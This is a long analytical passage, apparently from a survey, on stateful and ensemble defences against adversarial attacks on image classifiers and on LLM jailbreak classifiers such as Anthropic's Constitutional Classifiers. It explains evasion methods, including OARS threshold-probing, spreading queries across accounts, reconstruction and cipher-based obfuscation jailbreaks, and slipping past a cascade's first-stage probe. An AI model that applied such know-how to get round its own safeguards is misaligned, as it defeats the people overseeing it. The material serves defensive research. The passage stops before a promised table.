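The closest precedent in machine learning comes from attacks on programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still recognises it. Attackers without a copy of the classifier can find such an image by sending the classifier hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions and using each answer to choose the next change. Each query may look like an ordinary picture on its own, but the search can be detected because the queries are so similar to each other.

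This is a looser kind of compositional attack, because the final image does the harm by itself and the earlier queries only help the attacker find it. But detectors that examine single images had a poor record of recognising adversarial examples, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the attacker's search. Their system keeps a history of queries for each account. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. The detector calculates the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar queries in the account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the operator can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order.

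Chen and colleagues counted how often the detector fired before an attack succeeded, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker would need. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, one existing attack triggered 288 detections on average and another 6,377. They then attacked their own defence by altering the image in each query to disguise it. The most effective attack, which used a neural network to alter the images, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. When they replaced the similarity network with a simple comparison of pixels, the same attack triggered only 12 detections, so the defence depends as much on how it compares queries as on keeping a history of them.

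No operator can keep every query forever, and an attacker can exploit this. If the system deletes queries after 100 hours, an attacker who waits whenever a detection is near needs 97 waits of 100 hours, or more than a year, to produce one image. If the system keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the incriminating ones by sending unrelated images. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost the attacker about $1,500 in query fees, compared with $20 without the defence. Storing queries for 100 hours cost at most 14 cents per user per month.

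These estimates assume that the attacker can't spread the queries over many accounts. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that keeping a separate history for each user works only if the operator can reliably link queries to people and those people seldom collaborate. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that works without identifying who sent a query. It computes a fingerprint, a small set of codes, from each image and rejects the query if the fingerprint is too close to that of an earlier query from any user. Opening more accounts therefore gives the attacker no advantage. The standard attacks all failed against this defence.

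In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested both designs and two others against adaptive attackers. The defence with separate histories was easy to defeat because newer attacks needed far fewer queries. Spreading these queries over 2 to 21 accounts gave success rates of 98% to 100%. Some of the attacks had an easier task than those in the original evaluation, since they accepted any wrong label or could see the classifier's confidence scores. But the design also has a built-in limit, because the detector can't flag anything until an account has made 50 queries, and one attack needed only 67 queries in total.

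Feng and colleagues developed OARS, a strategy for attacking defences with a shared history. The attacker uses rejections to learn how different successive queries must be to get past the detector, then continues the search with queries that are just different enough. Against Blacklight, OARS versions of six attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 38% to 100% on ImageNet, which has larger images. At typical prices, the extra queries cost the attacker at most about $18.

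Stricter settings did little to help. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Adding a second defence, PIHA, didn't stop the attacks either. An operator could hide the threshold by answering suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, but an attacker could then get a wrong label for an unaltered image by sending it twice. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues formalized the trade-off between detection and false positives in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), proving upper limits on detection for a general class of similarity measures.

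Feng and colleagues also tested Blacklight on a text classifier, where it reduced the success rate of an attack that replaces words with synonyms from 100% to 0%. An adaptive version of the attack brought the rate back up to 78%, but it changed 20% of the words on average, which could easily change what a text means.

### Replies to the adaptive attacks

Later defences look at whole groups of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, building a graph, and scores the connected group. Even if an attacker keeps every query just far enough from its nearest neighbour to avoid a match, the queries together still form an unusually tight cluster. OARS attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

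The group score also helps avoid flagging harmless users who send similar images. When Li and colleagues used video frames as queries, their system flagged 0.23% of them, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. This problem doesn't show up in the 0.1% setting in Chen and colleagues' evaluation, because that setting is based on harmless images arriving in random order.

The new system needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, while the older ones need about five, so it can miss attacks that finish within ten queries. It also clears its records every 24 hours. Li and colleagues calculate that an attacker who stopped each day just before detection would need 333 days to finish, but they base this on an average attack of 6,721 queries. The shortest attack in their tests averaged 167 queries without a defence, and the system took about 45 queries to detect it, so by the same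 calculation that attack would take four days.

The detector in *AdvQDet* (2024) caught all six OARS attacks in its tests within three queries on average, and none of them succeeded. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found a further weakness in Blacklight, which is that small changes to an image can give it an apparently new fingerprint without the many test queries that OARS needs. Their system first collects similar queries using a looser and partly random comparison. It then tests whether the classifier's confidence follows a trend over time, as it tends to do when each query depends on earlier answers. Pictures from a fixed camera also resemble each other, but they usually show no such trend.

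On ImageNet, this system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged 96 of the 100 harmless sequences from cameras. The evidence on adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two OARS attacks on 20 images from each dataset, and neither got past the first stage of their system. But both attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had achieved success rates of 82% and 98% with them, so the test may have used a weaker version of the attacks. OARS was also designed for the older defences, and an attacker who studied the newer ones might do better.

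### From packets to intentions

A language-model filter can make the same mistake as a network monitor if it reads something different from what the model reads, for instance by skipping a file that the model opens. Developers can correct this by giving the filter the model's full input. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the filter can then reassemble the request as the model does. In a decomposition attack, however, the attacker may assemble the parts elsewhere, in which case the filter has no receiving computer to imitate.

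Memory is also less useful when the parts are few and different from each other. The detectors built by Chen, Li, Lee and their colleagues all need at least 15 related queries before they can flag anything, and Chen's needs 50. The decomposition attacks that Glukhov and colleagues tested used at most six exchanges. Blacklight can ignore who sent each image because near-copies are easy to match. Two requests for different parts of a program may have nothing obvious in common, so a stateful monitor of language-model users has to link them to the same person or detect a shared purpose.

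Developers must also decide how much to tell a user whose request they block. A refusal that names a harm category helps honest users understand what went wrong, but an attacker can also use it to learn which detector fired. OARS relied only on whether a request was answered or rejected.

The rule for putting the pieces together is the hardest part to transfer to AI filters. Packets have numbers that give their order, and a published specification defines how to combine them. A database auditor can solve equations to find out whether a set of answers reveals a salary. There is no comparable rule for determining what someone intends to do with a series of coding requests. A criminal and an authorised penetration tester may ask for the same components, which would combine into the same program.

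## Ensembles of specialised detectors and requests that cross categories

When developers find a kind of harm that falls between the categories two detectors cover, they can train another detector for it. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it added a classifier for a single jailbreak. A new detector helps only if it catches attacks the existing ones miss, and it will also block some harmless requests.

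### What each new detector costs

Suppose a system has 14 detectors, one for each harm category, and each flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Under the union rule, a harmless request gets through only if all 14 detectors pass it. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.999¹⁴, or about 98.6%, so the system blocks about 1.4% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for a single detector.

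A developer who can accept blocking only 0.1% of harmless requests must raise each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate falls to about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. The loss of recall depends on how well the detector separates harmful from harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted up by 4. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless requests then catches 82% of harmful ones, while a threshold that flags 0.007% catches only 58%, so each detector misses more than twice as many of the attacks it is meant to catch.

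Covering the gaps between categories in this way requires even more detectors. Fourteen categories form 91 pairs, so a developer who wanted a detector for every category and every pair would need 105. If each had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, together they would block about 10% of harmless requests. They would still not cover harms that need elements from three categories.

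### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% will get past both. This is right only if their errors are independent, so that the second detector does just as well on the attacks that the first one missed as on all the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

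p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is zero, multiplying their miss rates gives the share that both miss. If each detector has a miss rate of 10% and ρ is 0.4, that share is 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors miss the same cases, using 1,119 examples of actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safety system should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. Yang also paired one of the judges with a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

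The rules and the judge probably make different mistakes because they work differently, although Yang found too few cases that both missed to establish that their errors are independent. Even if the errors are independent, a detector can still perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases about cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which they were not written to cover.

A detector's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to its value in a group. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. By contrast, across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the original rules caught a total of 86 further cases, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. These counts treat a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the original rules add 31 cases and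 the remaining judge adds 21.

Detectors sometimes miss the same attacks because those attacks are hard for any detector. In Yang's data, this accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on the estimation method. A compositional attack is an extreme case, because detectors that each read one part may all lack the evidence they need, however different their designs. Using several strong language models may also help less than it seems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

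Yang's test did not include an adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, against an attacker that knew which safeguard it faced and searched for fluent prompts that would get past it. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model cut this to 3%, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference. One of these, a filter for improbable text, had blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-optimised suffix, but it blocked none of the fluent ones. The guard model was much weaker against a second kind of attack, which got past it 19% of the time.

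False alarms were also hard to predict from separate tests. Based on the combined results for each safeguard, the whole system was expected to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because such test prompts resemble harmful ones. The gap may arise partly because some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's behaviour before later ones run. Sequential designs can also help an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

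### Combined defences for image classifiers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already tested whether several weak defences make a strong one against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They attacked three combined defences, using an attacker that knew the classifier, its parameters and the defence. They measured how much they had to change images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

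Feature squeezing defends an image classifier by simplifying each image in two ways. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The classifier then labels the original image and both simplified versions, and the system flags the image if the results differ too much. Its inventors reported an accuracy of 99.74% against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues searched for alterations that fooled the classifier while keeping the results for all three versions similar, and succeeded on every image they tried.

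The next defence was the specialists+1 ensemble, which Abbasi and Gagné (2017) proposed in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. An altered image of a given digit usually fools a classifier into choosing one of a few other digits. For each digit, Abbasi and Gagné therefore trained one specialist classifier on the digits that attacked images of it are most often mistaken for, and another on the remaining digits. They added a generalist trained on all ten digits to these 20 specialists. Each digit is therefore in the training data of ten specialists and the generalist. If all 11 choose that digit, the system gives it as the answer with high confidence. Otherwise, the system averages the outputs of all 21 classifiers, which usually gives a low confidence, and can reject the image.

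He et al. chose a wrong digit at random for each image and searched for a change that would produce that label from every classifier that could assign it. This also succeeded every time.

Their last target was a union of three detectors that other researchers had developed separately. One was trained to recognise altered images directly, another did so from activity in the classifier's inner layers, and the third checked whether activity in the final hidden layer looked typical. The attack treated the highest of the three scores as a single score and pushed it below the threshold. The table gives the average distortion needed in each case:

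| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest component | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

The combinations usually made the attacker change the image more, but not enough to protect the classifier. A distortion of 4.76 on MNIST equals turning about 23 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.18 typically changes each colour value by about 0.3%, which a person wouldn't notice. Fooling the combined version of feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 even took less distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. These distortions come from particular searches and aren't proven minimums, so the lower figure may just mean that the search against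 the combination worked better.

The three detectors added little protection partly because an image that evaded one often evaded another. The typicality detector missed 96% of the images designed to evade the detector of altered images and 92% of those designed to evade the inner-layer detector. All three checked for traces of attacks on the same classifier, so an alteration that left fewer traces for one probably left fewer for the others too.

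Attacks transferred better in some directions than in others. Images designed to evade the typicality detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer, because a search can use all three scores from the start.

Abbasi and Gagné had assumed a much weaker attacker, with no knowledge of the ensemble. They produced their altered images by attacking a separate network. The ensemble was less confident in its wrong answers on these images than either a single network or an ensemble of five ordinary networks, so it could reject more of them. On CIFAR-10, it also became less confident about some unaltered images it had labelled correctly.

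In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) extended the defence to attackers with more knowledge and explained why a fixed threshold of 50% confidence works. If the 11 classifiers trained to recognise a digit don't all choose it, at most 10 of the 21 can vote for it. As long as the others give it almost no probability, its average confidence is at most about 10/21, or 48%.

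When the attacker had full access, the share of attacks that succeeded was:

| Images and attack | Single network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two steps | 90% | 72% | 45% |
| MNIST, ten steps | 67% | 49% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, two steps | 86% | 43% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, ten steps | 94% | 46% | 34% |

The specialists did best throughout, but on CIFAR-10 most of the improvement came from using several networks, whether or not they specialised. Abbasi and colleagues also designed 100 attacks against one specialist ensemble and tried them on another. The second ensemble failed to reject 26, though some of those images were so distorted that they might have misled a person.

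These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who asked how much distortion an attack needs if it can keep searching. Abbasi and colleagues counted how many attacks succeeded when the number of steps and the size of the changes were fixed. Specialists made quick attacks less reliable but did not stop an attacker who kept searching. They also made the system worse for ordinary users, as wrong answers and needless rejections on unaltered CIFAR-10 images together rose from 12% with a single network to 21%.

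### Ensembles of prompt detectors

Specialised detectors for language models have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BAGEL, an ensemble of nine small detectors. All nine start from the same 86-million-parameter model, but each is trained on a different dataset of malicious prompts. For each prompt, the system picks several detectors at random, usually five, adjusts their scores so that every threshold is 0.5, and averages the results.

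Averaging can pass a prompt that the union rule would block. If one specialist gives a prompt 0.9 and four others give it 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the prompt passes. This prevents one mistaken detector from blocking a harmless request, but it can also let through an attack that only one specialist detects. Averaging also doesn't let low scores accumulate as adding does, since the average of two scores of 0.4 is still 0.4.

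Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL on five datasets that they hadn't used for training. One randomly chosen detector reached an F1 of 0.710, five reached 0.757 and all nine reached 0.764. When a small extra model picked the most suitable specialist, adding two randomly chosen detectors was enough to reach 0.772. Most of the test prompts were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.886, higher than any of these results.

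With five detectors, BAGEL missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a single guard model from Google, missed 43% of malicious prompts but flagged 7% of harmless ones. Averaging the share of malicious prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed gives 75.1% for ShieldGemma and 67.5% for BAGEL. Both would probably flag a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary use, since at least 19% of the harmless test prompts were written to resemble jailbreaks.

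Adding a specialist helped when the developers had examples of the attack. Hassan and colleagues trained a tenth detector on a public collection of jailbreaks and retrained the selecting model to include it. When that model sent each prompt to a single detector, F1 on separate prompts from the same collection rose from 0.70 to 0.92. This is good evidence for adding a specialist after an attack becomes known, but much weaker evidence about attacks that fall between the existing datasets, because the developers have no examples of those to train on.

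The union rule increased false positives when the team applied BAGEL to conversations. Scoring each message separately and flagging the conversation if any message looked malicious cut the share of missed attacks from 10.6% to 5.4%, compared with scoring the conversation as a single text, but raised the false-positive rate from 74.8% to 89.4%. With false-positive rates this high, neither version would be usable.

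A system could instead choose its detectors to suit each input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, applied this approach to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. They tested several detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs and found that different detectors did best on different attacks. A small fine-tuned model called DeBERTa caught every attack in the tool category, while GPT-4o missed 21%. In the hidden category, DeBERTa missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%.

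The detectors therefore had useful differences, but a majority vote made poor use of them. A vote among the smaller detectors missed 25% of attacks, while GPT-4o alone missed 12%. SCOUT predicts which detectors will be right about a new input from their performance on similar examples. It runs those it predicts will be reliable and normally adds GPT-4o if their vote is uncertain. This system missed 6.3% of attacks, but it flagged 7.2% of harmless inputs, while GPT-4o alone flagged 2.1%.

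Adding two detectors to SCOUT raised the share of missed attacks to 10.2% but lowered the false-positive rate to 5.1%. In a vote, unlike a union, an extra detector can help outvote one that correctly flagged an attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who target the selection method, perhaps by disguising an input so that SCOUT sends it to detectors that are weak against it.

### Gaps within and between categories

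A guard model that covers many harm categories can still be unreliable in some of them. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples based on published safety policies. On categories from Instagram's policies, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Even 0.715 is not very good, because about half the benchmark's examples are unsafe, and a detector that flagged everything in such a set would score 0.667.

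The low average across 19 models suggests that many of them have the same weakness, so combining them may not fix it. Missed harms were a larger problem than false flags. Across social media platforms, about 70% of the models' flags were correct, but they caught only 48% of unsafe examples.

Training a model on more categories can improve its coverage without improving every category. Across four versions of Meta's Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. However, F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. An attacker who knows the weak categories may not need a compositional attack, because a request that falls wholly within one of them may already pass the filter.

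Kang and colleagues built each unsafe example to break a particular rule, so their benchmark doesn't test harms that need two categories at once. For example, a request might combine ordinary details about a named person with ordinary advice on persuasive writing. A privacy detector and a fraud detector could each give it a low score, even though the details and advice together would help somebody run a targeted scam.

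Direct tests of requests that cross harm categories appear to be scarce, and there is no good estimate of how often such requests succeed. Researchers have much better evidence on harm split between a prompt and its answer, between text and images, or over several messages, but those results shouldn't be assumed to hold for requests that cross categories. In those cases, a detector often fails because it never receives one of the parts. Detectors specialised in different harm categories may all read the same complete request. If they do, better training could in principle solve the problem.

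Training detectors by category may cause them to miss requests that cross categories. If developers give each harmful example a single label, the fraud detector may learn to classify examples labelled as privacy violations as harmless. Even if both detectors assign a request a mild risk score, the union rule blocks it only if at least one score crosses its detector's threshold, and doesn't combine the two.

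Some newer training methods focus on examples near category boundaries. *UniGuard* (2026) rates possible training examples partly by how close they are to the boundary between safety categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes harmless prompts that resemble a particular harm in topic or wording but differ in intent. Both methods could help a detector with ambiguous cases, but these differ from cross-category attacks. A request near a boundary may be plainly harmful and only hard to assign to a category, whereas in a cross-category attack neither element is harmful without the other.

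### One model or several

A single model that covers every category can learn these combinations if its training includes them. In an example from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), the guard model reads the full list of categories and the conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories that the text violates. The verdict doesn't have to depend on any one category reaching its own threshold. The developer can also set one false-positive rate for the verdict instead of dividing it among 14 detectors.

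A multi-label model loses some of this advantage if, like GLiGuard, it applies a union rule to its category scores. Its false alarms may overlap more than those of separate detectors because all its scores come from the same pass over the text. This overlap would keep the total false alarm rate below the 1.4% expected from independent errors. But a misleading phrase could also lower every score at once, which would make misses more likely.

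A single model may also depend heavily on the examples in its training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to distinguish attacks from harmless inputs. It was 97.3% accurate on their own benchmark, but its recall on three others was only 25% to 47%. Separate detectors are easier to update when a new attack appears, as BAGEL's tenth detector showed, and a set of rules may catch attacks that every language model misses. A developer could therefore use one broad model for the general verdict and add a few checks that work differently and catch attacks the model misses.

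The published comparisons don't settle which design is better for requests that cross categories. Hassan and colleagues report that they fine-tuned the trainable competitors on BAGEL's training data, but BAGEL and ShieldGemma differ in size and had very different false-positive rates. A fairer experiment would train one broad model and a set of specialists on the same examples, then set both to block the same share of harmless requests. The test would need requests with both elements of a cross-category harm, with each element alone, and with neither. Without the single-element requests, a detector could score well by flagging everything that mentions either subject.

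## Harm split within one prompt and its answer

A filter can use one detector that reads only the prompt and another that reads only the answer. Anthropic built such a filter in 2025, found attacks that exploited the split, and replaced it with a single detector that reads both.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues described Constitutional Classifiers, two fine-tuned language models that guard a third. Another model wrote synthetic prompts and answers to train them, based on a constitution of permitted and restricted content. The restricted content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

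The output classifier gives a score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict, from the tokens so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, with a label y of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, training minimises

λL + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

where pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after token t. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as this probability moves away from the label. The term λL rewards the classifier for predicting the next token correctly, which helps to prevent overfitting.

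In an automated test, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four entrants got detailed answers to all eight test questions. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Successful methods included using ciphers and replacing harmful terms with innocuous ones.

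Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen this. They trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or asked for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. Attackers could therefore exploit the output classifier's blind spot whenever the input classifier missed such a prompt.

### Two ways to exploit the division

Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes two kinds of attack that got past both classifiers. Reconstruction attacks got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a longer prompt for the model to reassemble.

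Output obfuscation makes the model disguise its answer. A classifier can learn to recognise some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the answer alone, but others depend on the prompt. If the prompt gives ordinary words a private meaning, an answer that uses them may look harmless. As in the earlier example of medicine doses, better training can't make up for the missing prompt. An attacker can combine the two methods, using reconstruction to get past the input classifier and obfuscation to get past the output classifier.

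Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. Another universal jailbreak encoded whole harmful interactions, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. The testers had more access than most attackers would, including to unguarded versions of the models, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores.

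These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. An attacker without expertise would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

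The difference between the two attacks is concerning because it suggests that someone could find another with a smaller penalty. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the results don't measure the penalty for that kind of disguise.

### How an exchange classifier scores an answer

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which considers the prompt when it judges the answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, notes that the guard model Llama Guard already did this. Anthropic's classifier does it while the main model is still writing.

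The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone and can block it immediately. If the prompt passes, the main model begins its answer. After each batch of tokens, the classifier scores the prompt x together with everything the model has written so far:

sₖ = f(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens written by the time of the kth check. If sₖ is above the threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the model writes another batch and the classifier checks again. An output-only classifier makes the same kind of calculation without x. The system stores the classifier's intermediate results for text already read, so each check processes only the new tokens.

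An answer passes only if every score stays below the threshold, so its highest score decides the outcome. A longer answer goes through more checks, so it has more chances to cause a false alarm. Similarly, a request has more chances to cause one when a developer adds detectors to a union.

Stopping an answer midway also can't take back what the user has already read. While testing an early version of the 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues received what looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

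Reading the prompt gives the classifier what it needs to interpret a disguised answer. The benefit against reconstruction attacks is less obvious, because the old input classifier also read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts to answer. The model has to reassemble the request, and the result often resembles ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

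The exchange classifier had no special training. It was an input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, that was given the answer to read as well. The new system took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

### A two-stage cascade

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small exchange classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger exchange classifier, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can have a fairly high false-positive rate because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

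The first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system averages 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. Cunningham and colleagues also used newer models and more efficient software, and the complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

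A first stage that read only prompts would use even less compute, but it would miss harmful answers to prompts that seemed safe. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested how well prompt risk identifies which answers to review. Reviewing the answer to every prompt with any sign of risk caught 77.3% of harmful answers, and only 12.8% of the reviewed answers were harmful. This method missed 32 harmful answers, all to prompts with a risk rating of zero.

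### Linear probes

Since the first stage accounts for most of the cascade's cost, replacing it with something cheaper saves the most. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which calculates

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is a list of numbers describing the main model's internal activity at token t, and w and b are learned in training. The result, called a logit, can be converted into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and higher logits mean that harm is more likely. The main model has already computed aₜ, so the probe adds very little work. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

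A single unusual token can produce a high logit, so training uses the average over 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

In use, the system replaces this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number.

The training labels cause another problem, since they describe whole exchanges and not individual tokens. Suppose two exchanges begin identically but only one becomes harmful. If training penalises errors equally at every token, as the 2025 loss does, it pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token by

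exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high logits. If the averaged logits at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 4, the last receives more than 99.9% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange with the same logits, nearly all the weight would fall on the mistaken 4, so the probe would incur a large penalty. This is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

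Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Attacks succeeded against it about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as against a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

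Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two classifiers did. This agrees with Yang's finding that detectors share fewer misses when they work in different ways.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its text. That is plausible for reconstruction attacks, because the model has to work out the real request before it can answer. But the published results combine all kinds of jailbreak, so they don't show how well the probe detects reconstruction attacks.

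### The final system and its costs

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0 and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 1. If the classifier gives it −3, the total is −0.8 and the exchange passes. If the classifier gives it 3, the total is 1.9 and the system blocks it. A union rule with the same threshold for each detector would block the exchange in both cases.

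An attacker who can fool the probe avoids the stronger classifier, because only exchanges that the probe escalates reach the classifier. ShieldFS, the ransomware detector, has a similar weakness. Anthropic's probe is less exposed because it also takes in both sides of the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the running costs and refusal rates of all four systems, including their own implementation of the old design:

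| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original 2025 paper to 0.05% in the final system. But the drop is about 32% when compared with the newer implementation of the old design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged in a month-long trial, so it may include some correct flags.

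### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks in each system, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much important detail as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

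The table gives the results. The 95% intervals follow from the counts if testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate:

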